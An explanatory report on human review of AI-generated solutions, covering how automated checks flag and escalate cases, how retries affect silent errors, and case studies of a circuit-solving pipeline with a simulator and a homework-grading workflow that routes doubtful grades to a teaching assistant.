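# Human correction of AI-generated solutions: which cases to hand over, and what a reviewer can fix

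## How a failed solution reaches a human reviewer

In human correction of AI-generated solutions, an AI model works a problem, a program tests the result, and a person repairs what fails the test. Researchers have tried this for solving engineering homework, translating mathematics into a form that computers can verify, and building test sets for other AI systems. The appeal is mostly that it saves labour. An instructor who needs reference solutions for eighty problems would like to review only ten of them and spend a minute on each. Whether that is possible depends on which cases the instructor receives and what the instructor can do with them.

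### The loop

In circuit problems, a figure supplies much of the question. *Enhancing Large Language Models for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes a pipeline from Georgia Tech for these problems, and variations of its stages appear elsewhere. The AI model that produces the solution, the *solver*, first turns the figure into a written description of the components and their values, how they are connected, and which end of each source is positive. It then works the problem from that description and the question text.

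The next step is the *automated check*, meaning any test of the solution that needs no person. Here the same model writes the circuit as an input file for ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator. The simulator computes the voltages and currents numerically, and a script compares them with the solver's answer. If the two agree, the solution passes. A disagreement is a *flag*. The first response to a flag takes little effort, since the model only has to run again to produce a new solution or a new simulator file for another comparison. The case goes to a person only if the mismatch persists. That handover is *escalation*, and the person who receives the case, typically an instructor or teaching assistant, is the *reviewer*.

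Disagreement among the solver's own answers can serve as the check instead of a simulator. In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, Cai, Chang and Han (2023) ran the solver five times on each problem and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy. An answer reached in a share p of the runs adds −p log p to the entropy, which is zero when all five runs agree and about 0.95 (in natural logarithms) when they split three, one and one. They sent the 40% of problems with the highest entropy to a person. Because this cut-off is by rank, it fixes the reviewer's workload in advance, regardless of how many problems the solver gets wrong.

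Other systems use a second model or a second version of the solution to find likely errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether a logical formula captures an English sentence. The model answers yes, no or "?", and proposes a rewrite when the answer is no, so that people can review the likely errors first. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns procedural manuals into tests for AI agents. A model independently generates two formal versions of the same rules, and a logic engine searches for behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids. MANTRA also tries automated repair first and turns to a person only if that fails.

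A repaired case should be checked again. In the workflow for formalised mathematics in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), an edited statement must pass the verification check before it counts as verified. The only exception is that a human expert, but not an automated agent, may mark a theorem as verified despite a failed check, for instance because the source contains a misprint.

### What the check gets right and wrong

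A solution is in fact either right or wrong, and the check either passes it or flags it, which makes four outcomes.

| | The check passes it | The check flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right solution** | The solution goes out, as it should | *False alarm*: a retry, or a reviewer's time, goes on a sound solution |
| **Wrong solution** | *Silent error*: the solution goes out and no reviewer sees it | The system retries, then escalates |

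(In the technical literature a silent error is usually a "false positive", because "positive" there means that the solution passed. Readers used to fire alarms will expect the opposite.)

Checks differ in which mistake they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies of checks used to train language models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based program that compares final answers rejected 10.4% of the right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the right answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones. The rule-based program's mistakes give the reviewer extra work. Most of the language model's mistakes are wrong answers that reach the people using the solutions and are discovered later, if at all.

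*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, warns that a flaw shared by the proposer and the verifier would pass undetected. Problems with figures are open to this kind of silent error. In the circuit pipeline, the solver and the simulator file both depend on the same written description of the figure. If that description is wrong, the solver's answer and the simulation can match even though both are for the wrong circuit.

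A circuit simulator cannot check every solution. It needs a number for every component, so it cannot test an answer written as a symbolic formula. The simulator ngspice also cannot directly establish that a given resistance draws the *maximum* power from a circuit. Chen and colleagues leave such problems for a person to verify, whether or not they have been flagged.

A subtler gap occurs when the check runs but covers only part of what matters. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), which concerns data for European train control, therefore assigns a human reviewer to whatever is "silently misaligned with intent" and leaves formal errors to the software. Without a standing arrangement like this, misalignments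 end up with the other silent errors in the table's lower left corner.

### What retries do

Retries look like a free way to spare the reviewer. They are not quite free. Suppose that the solver gets a certain kind of problem right with probability p on each fresh attempt, and that the check flags a share f of right solutions and passes a share s of wrong ones. If the system retries until something passes, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

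(1 − p)s / [(1 − p)s + p(1 − f)]

and the number of attempts does not appear in it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about computer code that models rewrite until it passes its tests: no amount of computing lowers that share. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact law of the same kind for AI agents.

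Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let f be 5% and s be 10%. On easy problems, with p at 0.8, about 2.6% of accepted solutions are wrong. On hard ones, with p at 0.2, it is 30%. Now cap the attempts on the hard problems:

| Hard problems | Right and accepted | Silent error | Sent to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| Up to three attempts | 43% | 18% | 39% |

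The retries nearly halve the number of cases the reviewer receives, but about three in ten of the cases they remove have wrong solutions. This assumes that each attempt is independent. Retrying doesn't help a solver that misreads the same figure in the same way every time.

### What the reviewer can do about it

The reviewer of a flagged case must first decide whether the solver or the check is wrong. If the check is wrong, the reviewer approves the solution. Otherwise, the reviewer has several options, some of which take much more work than others.

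*Diagram correction* means repairing the solver's description of the figure and letting it solve again. The idea predates today's language models. The image classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predict human-readable attributes and then compute a label from them, so a user can correct a wrong attribute and have the label recomputed. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with captions. Adding one fitting concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. The researchers took that concept from each image's true class, so the result applies only to a reviewer who already knows the answer.

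*Reasoning feedback* is a comment on a wrong step, after which the solver tries again. It is needed because a correct reading does not guarantee a correct answer. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out that the second stage can go wrong even when the attributes are right, and the reviewer then has nothing in the reading to correct. Cai and colleagues used a strict form of this feedback, in which reviewers could only modify, add or delete single sentences in the solver's reasoning. The solver then answered again from the edited version.

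The reviewer can also write the answer by hand or declare the case unresolved, for example because the figure is illegible or the question has two readings. Someone building a test set can drop an unresolved item, but an instructor who has to give a class the solution by a deadline still needs an answer.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human involvement by what it acts on. Clarification acts on the input, feedback on the output, and control on the action. Under this scheme, correcting a diagram is a late clarification, made after the solver has settled on an interpretation. Writing the answer by hand is a takeover, which is a form of control.

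### One small circuit, wrong in two ways

An example problem has a figure with a 12 V source on the left, positive terminal at the top. The positive terminal connects through a 2 kΩ resistor, R1, to point B, and B connects through a 4 kΩ resistor, R2, down to the negative terminal, which is taken as zero volts. The task is to find the voltage v at B and the current i through R2, marked with a downward arrow. The resistances add up to 6 kΩ, so i = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA and v = 2 mA × 4 kΩ = 8 V.

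In the first version, the solver misreads the polarity of the source. Its description puts the positive terminal at the bottom, and its algebra is correct for that wrong circuit, giving i = −2 mA and v = −8 V. If the simulator file comes from the same description, ngspice returns the same two values and the error goes undetected. The case reaches a reviewer only if some step reads the figure a second time. If the step that writes the simulator file does so and gets the polarity right, the simulation gives 8 V, which disagrees with the solver's −8 V, and the case is flagged. The reviewer then compares the description with the figure, changes "bottom" to "top", and reruns the solver, without needing to comment on its algebra.

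In the second version the description is correct. The solver finds v = 8 V but then writes i = −v/R2 = −2 mA, as though the arrow pointed upwards. The simulator gives 2 mA, so the solution is flagged, but proofreading the description reveals no error. The solver needs a remark such as "The arrow for i enters R2 at its positive end, so i = +v/R2."

The wrong current is −2 mA in both versions, so a reviewer who sees only that number cannot tell which repair is needed. If the reviewer guesses badly and tells the solver in the first version that the sign of i is wrong, the solver may flip only that sign and leave the upside-down source and the −8 V uncorrected. If the problem had asked only for i, the new answer would match the simulator and be sent to students with a false derivation.

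The same circuit can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the problem asks how much current the source delivers, and the solver correctly answers 2 mA. *Independent Sources for Voltage or Current*, a page of the ngspice manual, defines current through a source as positive when it flows from the positive node through the source to the negative one, so the simulator reports −2 mA for this source. Unless the comparison script allows for this, it will flag the correct answer, and a reviewer who trusts the simulator will replace it with a wrong one.

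### What "competent" has to mean

Chen and colleagues write that, as long as the remaining cases come to human attention, "a competent human assistant can correct the solutions" by fixing the reading of the diagram or by giving feedback on the reasoning. That condition excludes silent errors. Otherwise, the claim depends mostly on what "competent" means. Judging by the little circuit, a competent reviewer must be able to recognise that a solution is wrong, locate the error, and express a repair that the solver can use. Someone who can do one of these may still fail at another.

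A reviewer may reject a correct solution, as with the source current above, or accept a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes the second error more likely.

Finding the faulty step in a solution is a separate skill from judging whether the solution is correct, and seemingly a harder one. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates examined worked solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. Those who saw the reasoning as plain text judged its correctness with 73.5% accuracy but identified the faulty step with only 66.1% accuracy. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time also struggled to find logical mistakes, but could often repair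 them once given their location. If that holds for current solvers, a reviewer may need to do little more than point to the faulty line.

Finding the fault may not be enough for a reviewer to correct a solution, because whether a fix works depends on the solver as much as on the reviewer. In one variant of the classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, replacing the predicted attributes with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second stage had learned to use attributes whose meanings differed slightly from their labels. A reviewer who correctly fixed an attribute there could make the final prediction worse. Cai and colleagues also found some wrong chains of reasoning that none of their three editing operations could fix.

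A reviewer who can solve the problem unaided can ignore the solver's reasoning and write the answer by hand, without locating the error or phrasing a repair. In that sense a competent person can fix nearly every case, but only by doing the work the system should have saved. The claim that a reviewer can fix a case is interesting only when the repair is small, such as a changed word in a description or a one-line comment. Whether a small repair succeeds depends on both the reviewer and the particular solver.

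## Case report: circuit problems solved by a model, a simulator and an instructor

The claim about the competent reviewer is based on a trial with 83 homework problems, which Chen and colleagues published in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66 when given only each problem and its figure. Inside the pipeline, it solved 76 with a retry but no human review, and 81 with a person's help. The reviewer thus accounts for five of the 15 additional problems solved, but these totals don't show how much reviewing those five took.

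### Eighty-three problems from one textbook

The problems come from an undergraduate circuits course at Georgia Tech, which adapts them from a textbook by Svoboda and Dorf. They range from simple resistor networks to amplifiers, switched circuits and alternating current. The course set has 86 problems, but the researchers left out three because they ask for Bode plots (graphs of a circuit's response against frequency), which are hard to grade automatically.

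The group had already built an AI tutor for the course, and the tutor needs a worked reference solution for each problem before it can comment on homework. Instructors had to prepare these by hand. A mistake in a reference solution can spread, since the tutor compares every student's work with it. (The same group has also studied homework grading, in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026).)

In the baseline test, an answer counted as right if its final result matched the textbook's. Seventeen answers did not match. Gemini reversed the polarity of a source in six problems, got the direction of a current wrong in five, misread the wiring in two and made another analysis error in five. One problem had two of these kinds of error.

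### From the figure to the comparison

The pipeline deals with polarity first. Gemini often reversed a source's polarity when given the whole diagram but almost never when given the source alone, so two programs cut the sources out of the figure. YOLO, an object detector that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,607 labelled circuit images, finds the independent sources. A dependent source's value follows a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit. The textbook uses diamonds only for these sources, so a short script can find them by looking for four-sided figures with nearly equal sides.

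Gemini then reads the polarity again from each cropped image, and this second reading overrides the first. Nobody knows in advance which diagrams Gemini has misread, so every figure with a source goes through the procedure. None of the later failures involved a reversed source, but two of the six problems with polarity errors at baseline came out wrong again on the first pipeline attempt, one because of a wrong current direction and the other because of misread wiring.

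Labelled currents are handled only with a more careful prompt, which requires Gemini to state which way the arrow points and trace the current from one node, through a named component, to the next.

Gemini drafts the simulator file, corrects the syntax in a second pass, and compares the file with its own description of the circuit in a third. Some problems require finding a component value that will produce a given voltage. In those cases, Gemini's answer goes into the file as a known quantity, and the test is whether the simulator reproduces the given voltage.

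The simulator prints a column of numbers, while the solver often gives a formula. To compare them, Gemini writes a small program that evaluates the formula at the simulator's time steps, and a fixed script checks that the differences are small throughout. If they are not, the script still accepts the answer if the last 5% of the points agree, since a simulation may need time to settle.

That second chance can let a wrong answer through. In problem P 8.3-5, the correct voltage is v(t) = 10 − 5e^(−12.5t) volts. After half a second the formula gives 9.990 V, but the simulator gives 9.892 V because the file models the open switch as a very large resistor instead of a break in the wire. The script must therefore tolerate errors of about 1%. If the solver had written e^(−25t), making the voltage rise twice as fast, the result would also be close to 10 V by the end of the run, and the script would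 probably accept it. Chen and colleagues report that the script correctly distinguished matches from mismatches on every problem it handled, so it accepted no wrong answers of this kind in this trial.

On a retry, the solver runs at a slightly higher "temperature", which makes its output more random. The first of the two human steps is diagram correction, in which a person proofreads the written description of the diagram. The second is reasoning feedback.

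### What the simulator caught

The simulator could test 66 of the 83 problems. Sorting the solver's first attempts by whether they were right and whether the simulator agreed gives this table:

| First attempt, 66 testable problems | Simulator agrees | Simulator disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Right solution** | 52 | 2 false alarms |
| **Wrong solution** | 1 silent error | 11 flagged errors |

This is a good result for an automated check. Of the 53 solutions that passed, 52 were right. The check missed one of the 12 wrong solutions, but with so few errors the estimated miss rate is imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 38%.

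However, a flag was a poor guide to the right answer. Once all the files ran, 59 of the 66 simulations gave the correct result and seven gave a wrong one. Two of the seven are the false alarms and one is the silent error. The other four must be from problems that the solver also got wrong, with a different wrong answer. So among the 13 flagged problems, the simulator was right in seven, the solver in two, and neither in four. An instructor who copied the simulator's number into the answer key would have introduced or kept an error in six of the 13. Both false alarms disappeared when Gemini rewrote the simulator file.

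The check also did better on errors in current direction or algebra than on misread wiring. Gemini misread the wiring in four of the testable problems. It still got both answers right in one of these, P 2.5-2, where the question described the connections in words. The other three solutions were wrong, and the simulator flagged two of them. It flagged all nine of the remaining wrong solutions, where Gemini had the wiring right but got a current direction or the algebra wrong. Three cases are too few for a rate, but one would expect this difference because the check takes the wiring from the solver's own description.

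### P 8.4-1: two matching wrong answers

The misread problem that passed is P 8.4-1. Gemini got the connections wrong in the written description used for both the solution and the simulator file, so the two answers agreed. The prompt for the solving step mentions the original diagram, but the written description takes precedence if they conflict. Gemini would therefore have had to use the wrong connections even if it had read the diagram correctly at that step.

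No person saw the error either, because only problems whose answers disagreed were proofread. Chen and colleagues think such coincidences are uncommon because visual errors are largely random and may make a circuit harder or impossible to solve. They propose that a person proofread the circuit information, and they are building a tool that redraws the circuit from the description so the reviewer can compare it with the original. In this trial, checking every solution that passed would have meant reviewing 53 more diagrams to find one error.

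The paper's tables suggest a method that needs fewer reviews. In the baseline test, the plain model had solved P 8.4-1 correctly, working straight from the picture. Comparing the pipeline's accepted answers with the model's baseline answers would have flagged P 8.4-1, along with eight correct solutions to problems the baseline had got wrong. The baseline answer would have exposed the error because it did not depend on the faulty description. Finding one silent error would have taken nine extra reviews rather than 53, though this is hindsight about a single case.

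Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, tested how different a second reading of an image has to be from the first, using drawings of grids in which lines join numbered points. The Gemini model tested missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. Liu had it read each of 96 large drawings twice and settle any disagreement by looking at a close-up. It transcribed 57 drawings perfectly when both readings were upright, and 86 when the second used a rotated copy. Looking again at the same image apparently tends to repeat the same omissions. Grid drawings have no resistors or sources, so the numbers will not carry over to circuits, but rotating a figure before writing the simulator file would be easy to try.

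### P 10.6-4: a reviewer's comment that did not help

P 10.6-4 failed differently. The simulator flagged it, a person found nothing wrong with the description, and the solution was still wrong after the feedback step. The problem asks for three currents in an alternating-current circuit. Each is a phasor, a complex number that records the size and timing of an oscillation. The circuit laws give three equations, with j for the square root of −1:

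(65 − j35) I₁ + (−25 + j50) I₃ = 48∠75°

(32 − j34) I₂ + j50 I₃ = −48∠75°

(−25 + j50) I₁ + j50 I₂ + (25 − j60) I₃ = 0

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of this algebra for current models. That can't be the whole explanation, because P 10.6-4 is not on the list of baseline failures, which means the same model had solved it without help. The record fits better with a long calculation that the model gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

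An instructor could have solved this problem easily. Standard numerical software solves three linear equations in a fraction of a second, and the instructor could have pasted in the result. The problem counts as a failure because the reviewer's role was to comment and let Gemini try again, so it is mainly evidence about the limits of feedback. The experiments on models address whether solvers resist correction more generally.

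### What the reviewer added

The human contribution is easiest to see when each stage has its own row.

| Stage | Right, out of 83 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone (baseline) | 66 | |
| Pipeline, first attempt | 71 | +5 |
| Second attempt, no human help | 76 | +5 |
| Third attempt, after diagram proofreading | 77 | +1 |
| Fourth attempt, after reasoning feedback | 81 | +4 |

In the third-attempt row, the paper gives 77/83 as 93.98%, but 77/83 is 92.77%, and 93.98% would be 78/83. The same table lists six problems still wrong at that stage, which is consistent with 77 correct. If 77 is right, one new correct answer (P 9.6-1) came with proofreading the diagrams and four came with feedback on the reasoning.

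After the unaided retry, six flagged solutions were still wrong. The two human steps corrected five of the six, a fix rate with a 95% interval from 36% to nearly 100%. The reviewer fixed five of the seven remaining errors if the count includes P 8.4-1, which no reviewer received.

Chen and colleagues infer from the four-to-one split that Gemini has more trouble analysing circuits than reading them. The split is weak support for this, because cropping the images had already removed the most common reading error before a person looked at the diagrams, and the reviewer could not see the misread diagram in P 8.4-1. One of the four later successes, P 5.2-1, is also ambiguous. The table still lists misread wiring as a partial cause of its failure after the proofreading step, so the final comment may have corrected the reading as well as the reasoning.

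Some of the corrections that followed the reviewer's comments may have been due to luck, because each comment also came with another attempt. Of the 11 wrong solutions that the simulator flagged, the solver corrected five on a plain rerun. If it had the same 45% chance of solving each of the five problems in the feedback step without a comment, it would have solved four or more about 14% of the time. The chance was probably lower for these problems, since the solver had already failed each at least twice, so the comments most likely did help. But the trial had no comparison group in which the solver tried again without a comment, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

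Between the run that solved 66 problems and the one that solved 71, the lists of failures show that ten problems went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. These changes give a sense of how much the results vary between runs, though some must come from the new prompts and cropped images. With one run of each version, there is no way to tell how many. Both of the problems that the full pipeline failed to solve are among the five that went from right to wrong.

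Chen and colleagues also describe no reviewers from outside the project, and they had the textbook's answers to judge each solution by. A teaching assistant preparing solutions to new problems has no such key, and a wrong step is harder to find without knowing the final answer. In a study by Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Interaction*, 24 undergraduates without a key compared AI answers to digital-logic questions. On the seven questions that no model got right, the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. An instructor should do much better, but we can't tell from the circuit trial how much better.

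### How much work was left

Chen and colleagues give four figures for the reviewer's workload, each counting something different. The last two rows below come from combining their lists.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 8.43% | 7 problems that the simulator could not test |
| "less than 20%" | Not spelled out; the 13 diagrams would fit |
| 15.66% | 13 diagrams to proofread |
| 26.51% | 22 full solutions to review |
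| 36% | 30 different problems that needed a person in some way |
| 39% | 32 problems, including those reworded beforehand |

The lowest figure leaves out every flagged problem and ten of the 17 untestable ones. Nine of those ten have no diagram and the other is a simple conversion exercise, and they are left out on the grounds that Gemini is good at such problems. The 22 full solutions cover all 17 untestable problems and the five whose answers still disagreed after three attempts. Those five are also among the 13 with diagrams to proofread, so the reviewer handles 13 + 17 = 30 different problems, or 36% of the set. In general, review load is the untestable share plus the flagged share, which is written as a formula in the theory of escalation.

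Before the trial, the researchers had also reworded four problem statements that Gemini tended to misinterpret. In three amplifier circuits, it confused a labelled current with the current through a different component, so they added a sentence specifying where the labelled current flows. In the fourth problem, they specified that a switch had been open for a long time before it closed. Two of the four are already among the 30, so 32 problems in total had some human input.

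Chen and colleagues consider such rewording a minor job because the trouble is easy to spot in advance. That may be true for someone who knows the model's usual errors, but that person still has to look through the whole problem set for amplifiers and switches, and the percentages don't include that time.

Some of the prompts are specific to this problem set. One tells Gemini that every switch has two terminals and that it must start again if it detects three. That rule holds for these 83 problems, but another textbook would need different instructions, which someone would have to work out.

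The two human steps involved 35 reviews (13 diagrams and 22 solutions) and changed five answers from wrong to right. Almost half of the reviews were of the 17 untestable solutions, and these led to no corrections because Gemini had already solved all 17 problems. Skipping such reviews in future would still be risky, because the plain model got two of the same problems wrong in the baseline test (P 3.2-2 and P 6.4-5), and without a simulator or an answer key nobody would have known.

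A better way to save effort is to proofread diagrams only after the second attempt. The 13 diagrams came from all the problems whose answers disagreed at first, and retries settled about half of those disagreements without help. Judging by the lists of failures, the proofreader would have had six diagrams to check instead of 13, and the number of problems that needed a person would have dropped from 30 to 23 (28% of the set).

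These figures are all counts, but an instructor cares about time. Chen and colleagues recorded no review times and did not time anyone writing the 83 solutions by hand. Checking the description of three resistors and a battery might take a minute, while checking the solution for a circuit with a switch and two storage elements could take nearly as long as writing one. The counts make it plausible that the pipeline greatly reduces an instructor's work, but the trial did not measure the time saved.

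### What newer models change

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison, testing nine models on 1,000 circuit problems from textbooks and problem collections, each with its diagram. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 84.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.4%. Two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.6, reached about 84%. Stronger models have come out since the test appeared in August 2026, so these scores are better read as a lower bound on what the best models can now do.

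Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3% and its predecessor 79.5%, but they were tested on different problems, so the small difference doesn't show that little has changed. A third of the newer problems require long chains of dependent steps, and Yang and colleagues give credit only when every requested quantity is right. All nine models did worse on the long-chain problems than on medium-length ones; GPT-5.6-sol fell from 88% to 80%.

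The errors that Yang and colleagues describe are similar to those in the Georgia Tech solutions. In one case, a model reported an intermediate current of 1 A instead of the current the question asked for, which was 3 A. In another, it left out a factor of one half and gave 25 W instead of 12.5 W. An automated check is still useful here, because a simulator should flag both mistakes if its file measures the right quantity.

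Reading the wiring remains the weak point, at least in models where it has been measured separately. In *Circuit-MLLM*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 identified component types correctly 96% of the time, but when asked to list everything connected to a given component, it produced exactly the right list in only 30% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on circuit diagrams did so in 57%. Newer general models read figures better, and a circuit designer writing in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2026) found Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro much more proficient at it than other tools, though that is one expert's impression. A reviewer can spot a reversed plus sign at a glance but has to trace the wires to find a missing connection.

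Sadia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, measured how much such misreadings reduce accuracy. Their system uses a language model to write and interpret simulator files, and the simulator does nearly all of the calculation. With GPT-5.1 as the model and a correct, human-checked list of connections for each circuit, the system answered 83% of textbook-style questions correctly. When GPT-5.1 had to extract the connections from the diagram itself, accuracy fell to 65%. On a second set of questions, accuracy fell from 81% to 51%.

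Those gaps are roughly the most that perfect diagram correction could add to that system, and they are far larger than the single answer it added at Georgia Tech. The two results are compatible because Gemini did the algebra itself at Georgia Tech, so many of its errors were in reasoning, and cropped images had already dealt with polarity. When a simulator does the algebra, misread diagrams account for a larger share of the remaining errors. A reviewer of such a system would spend more time on diagrams and less on comments about the reasoning.

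Better solvers will therefore reduce the reviewer's work unevenly. Fewer wrong solutions mean fewer flags. But if the remaining errors are mostly misread wiring, more of them may be like P 8.4-1, where the solver and the simulator give the same answer for the wrong circuit. At Georgia Tech, 17 of the 30 problems that needed a person did so because the simulator could not test them. Even if the solver made no mistakes, a person would still have to check those 17, unless the instructor decided to trust the solver or someone built another check.

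## Case report: sending doubtful homework grades to a teaching assistant

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* describes the Georgia Tech group's work on grading students' handwritten homework. A simulator can test a circuit solution but not a grade, so the group instead used a model that searches for signs of misread handwriting. A teaching assistant graded the cases the model could not settle. A silent error here is a wrong grade that no person checks. In the better-known of two trials, the assistant received only 3.3% of the solutions.

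### From a handwritten page to a grade

The dataset holds 1,334 solutions to 62 problems from the same Svoboda and Dorf textbook, written by 29 students in spring 2025. Experts corrected machine transcripts of 513 solutions, by 11 students, against the original pages. The other 821, by 18 students, have expert grades but no corrected transcripts, and the researchers kept them for testing. For an earlier study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (2025), the group itself converted 283 student solutions to typed text because models could not yet read the handwriting reliably.

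Grading uses two models. The first, the recogniser, transcribes the formulas on the page and describes any sketches in words. It also receives the problem statement, which helps it read unclear symbols. The second model, GPT-5.1 in every test, receives the transcript but not the handwriting. It compares the transcript with a reference solution and a rubric, and deducts points for wrong equations, faulty methods, units, arithmetic and missing parts. The deductions are small. The rubric for problem P 9.7-2 deducts 0.01 points for most slips and 0.05 for a missing part.

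The researchers compared these grades with the experts' at three levels. Binary agreement means both grades record a mistake or neither does. Type agreement requires the same categories of mistake, and point agreement also requires the same deduction in each category.

### Misreadings behind correct grades

The best of the six recognisers, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, made at least one error in 37.62% of the 513 solutions. Only 7.60% of its 310 errors, or roughly two dozen, changed a grade.

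| Who read the page | Solutions with a misreading | Misreadings that changed a grade | Point agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (corrected transcripts) | | | 74.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.62% | 7.60% | 74.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.52% | 14.72% | 69.40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.54% | 17.89% | 61.99% |
| Graduate grader, working without a model | | | 81.29% |

A grade can be correct even when the model misread the student's work, because the rubric covers only part of the page. In one answer to P 9.4-2, the student drew three components in parallel, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described them as in series. The student also wrote "t ≥ 0" after the final formula, which the model read as "+ 20". The first error doesn't affect the grade if the rubric ignores the sketch, but the second changes the answer that the grader sees. Misread symbols changed grades more often than misread sketches did (11.3%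 against 4.8% for Gemini 3 Pro). With coarse grades, even more misreadings go unnoticed, because a solution with one real mistake counts as faulty whether or not the transcript adds a second.

So a good grading record is weak evidence that the model can read the page. A tutor that comments on individual steps, or a program that turns a student's sketch into a simulator file, could fail because of reading errors that didn't show up in the grades.

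The error counts are partly automated. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each transcript with the corrected version, and in a check on 186 transcripts it found 296 of the 326 errors an expert had marked. The corrected versions also began as Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts, so any misreading the proofreaders missed favours that model.

More accurate transcripts would barely improve the grading, though. GPT-5.1 matched the experts' points on 381 of the 513 solutions with Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts and on 382 with the corrected ones, so 131 disagreements remained even when the transcript was right. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, found nearly the opposite in two university courses, where transcription caused 87% of the best model's errors. Much of the difference may be because their grader only had to decide whether each rubric item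 applied, which is easier than matching an expert's deductions in five categories. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) is closer to the Georgia Tech result. It links unstable grading of handwritten physics more to weak reasoning than to poor reading.

### How a grade reaches the assistant

The routing rule uses a detector, which is again GPT-5.1. Experts wrote its instructions from the misreadings they had corrected in the 513 transcripts. The test solutions were first graded as usual, and only those that lost points went on to the detector.

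The detector receives the problem statement, the correct final answer and the transcript. The prompt does not list the student's page as an input, so the detector mostly has to infer misreadings from inconsistencies in the text. A single odd line in an otherwise consistent derivation suggests a misreading, because a student's own mistake usually carries through to later lines. If adding a minus sign makes the algebra work, the detector should assume the recogniser dropped one.

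In the main text of *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, the detector next states high or low confidence in each suspected error. In the prompt printed in the appendix, it instead labels each issue as a recognition error, a student's mistake or "uncertain", which stands for low confidence. The "uncertain" label is for cases where the context does not help and the number is easy to confuse with the expected one, such as a 4 that might be a 9. A solution with an uncertain issue goes to the teaching assistant. GPT-5.1 regrades the others using the detector's report, ignoring deductions that a misreading probably caused. It may also deduct for a student's mistake that the first round missed, though its instructions are to be conservative about this.

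One printed transcript shows why the detector's task is difficult. It is a student's answer to P 10.6-4, the problem with three phasor currents that the circuit-solving pipeline failed to solve. The third equation contains 25 − j160 where the circuit requires 25 − j60. Either the student wrote a stray 1 or the recogniser added it. The currents at the bottom of the page satisfy the equations only with 60, so the student presumably calculated with the right number. The detector's rules do not attribute a mid-derivation slip to the student if the final answer is correct, so the student would lose no marks for this one. That seems fair here, but the same rule would also protect a student who got the derivation wrong and copied the answer from a friend.

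The detector's prompt includes an instruction to use the "uncertain" label sparingly. The 3.3% therefore partly depends on that instruction, and with different wording the assistant could have received many more solutions or hardly any.

### What the regrading changed

The researchers ran the workflow once with each of two recognisers. The table converts some of their percentages of the 821 test solutions into counts.

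| Recogniser | Point agreement before | After | Net gain | Regraded by the model | Regraded by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.91% | 74.42% | 37 solutions | 169 (20.6%) | 27 (3.3%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.87% | 75.76% | 73 solutions | 206 (25.1%) | 36 (4.4%) |

The gains look too large to be chance. Rules drawn from Gemini 2.5 Pro's misreadings also worked for GPT-5.1, which is encouraging, although GPT-5.1 misread more and so had more to gain.

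The researchers give only combined results, so the assistant's share of the improvement is unknown. Even if the assistant turned all 27 grades from wrong to right, at least ten of the 37 gained must have come from the model's regrading. With GPT-5.1 as the recogniser, the model's share is at least 37 of 73, and it could be nearly all of them. As in the circuit-solving trial, the researchers did not compare the method with a plain second attempt, which may account for part of the model's contribution.

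The agreement figures are less impressive next to a simple baseline. The students' accuracy on the test set was 71.86%, or 590 solutions. If the experts deducted nothing from those, a program that gave everybody full marks would match the experts' points 71.86% of the time. The first round of grading matched them less often than that with either recogniser. After regrading, the workflow matched them on more solutions than the program would, by 21 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 32 with GPT-5.1. The comparison shows how much of the agreement comes from solutions with nothing wrong in them.

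Faulty solutions are harder to grade in other subjects as well as in circuits. The physics study found that every model it tested made larger grading errors on imperfect handwritten solutions than on perfect ones. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* that vision models do worse on the work of struggling students and misdiagnose those students' errors. The average error rate for a whole class will therefore understate how often these students receive a wrong grade.
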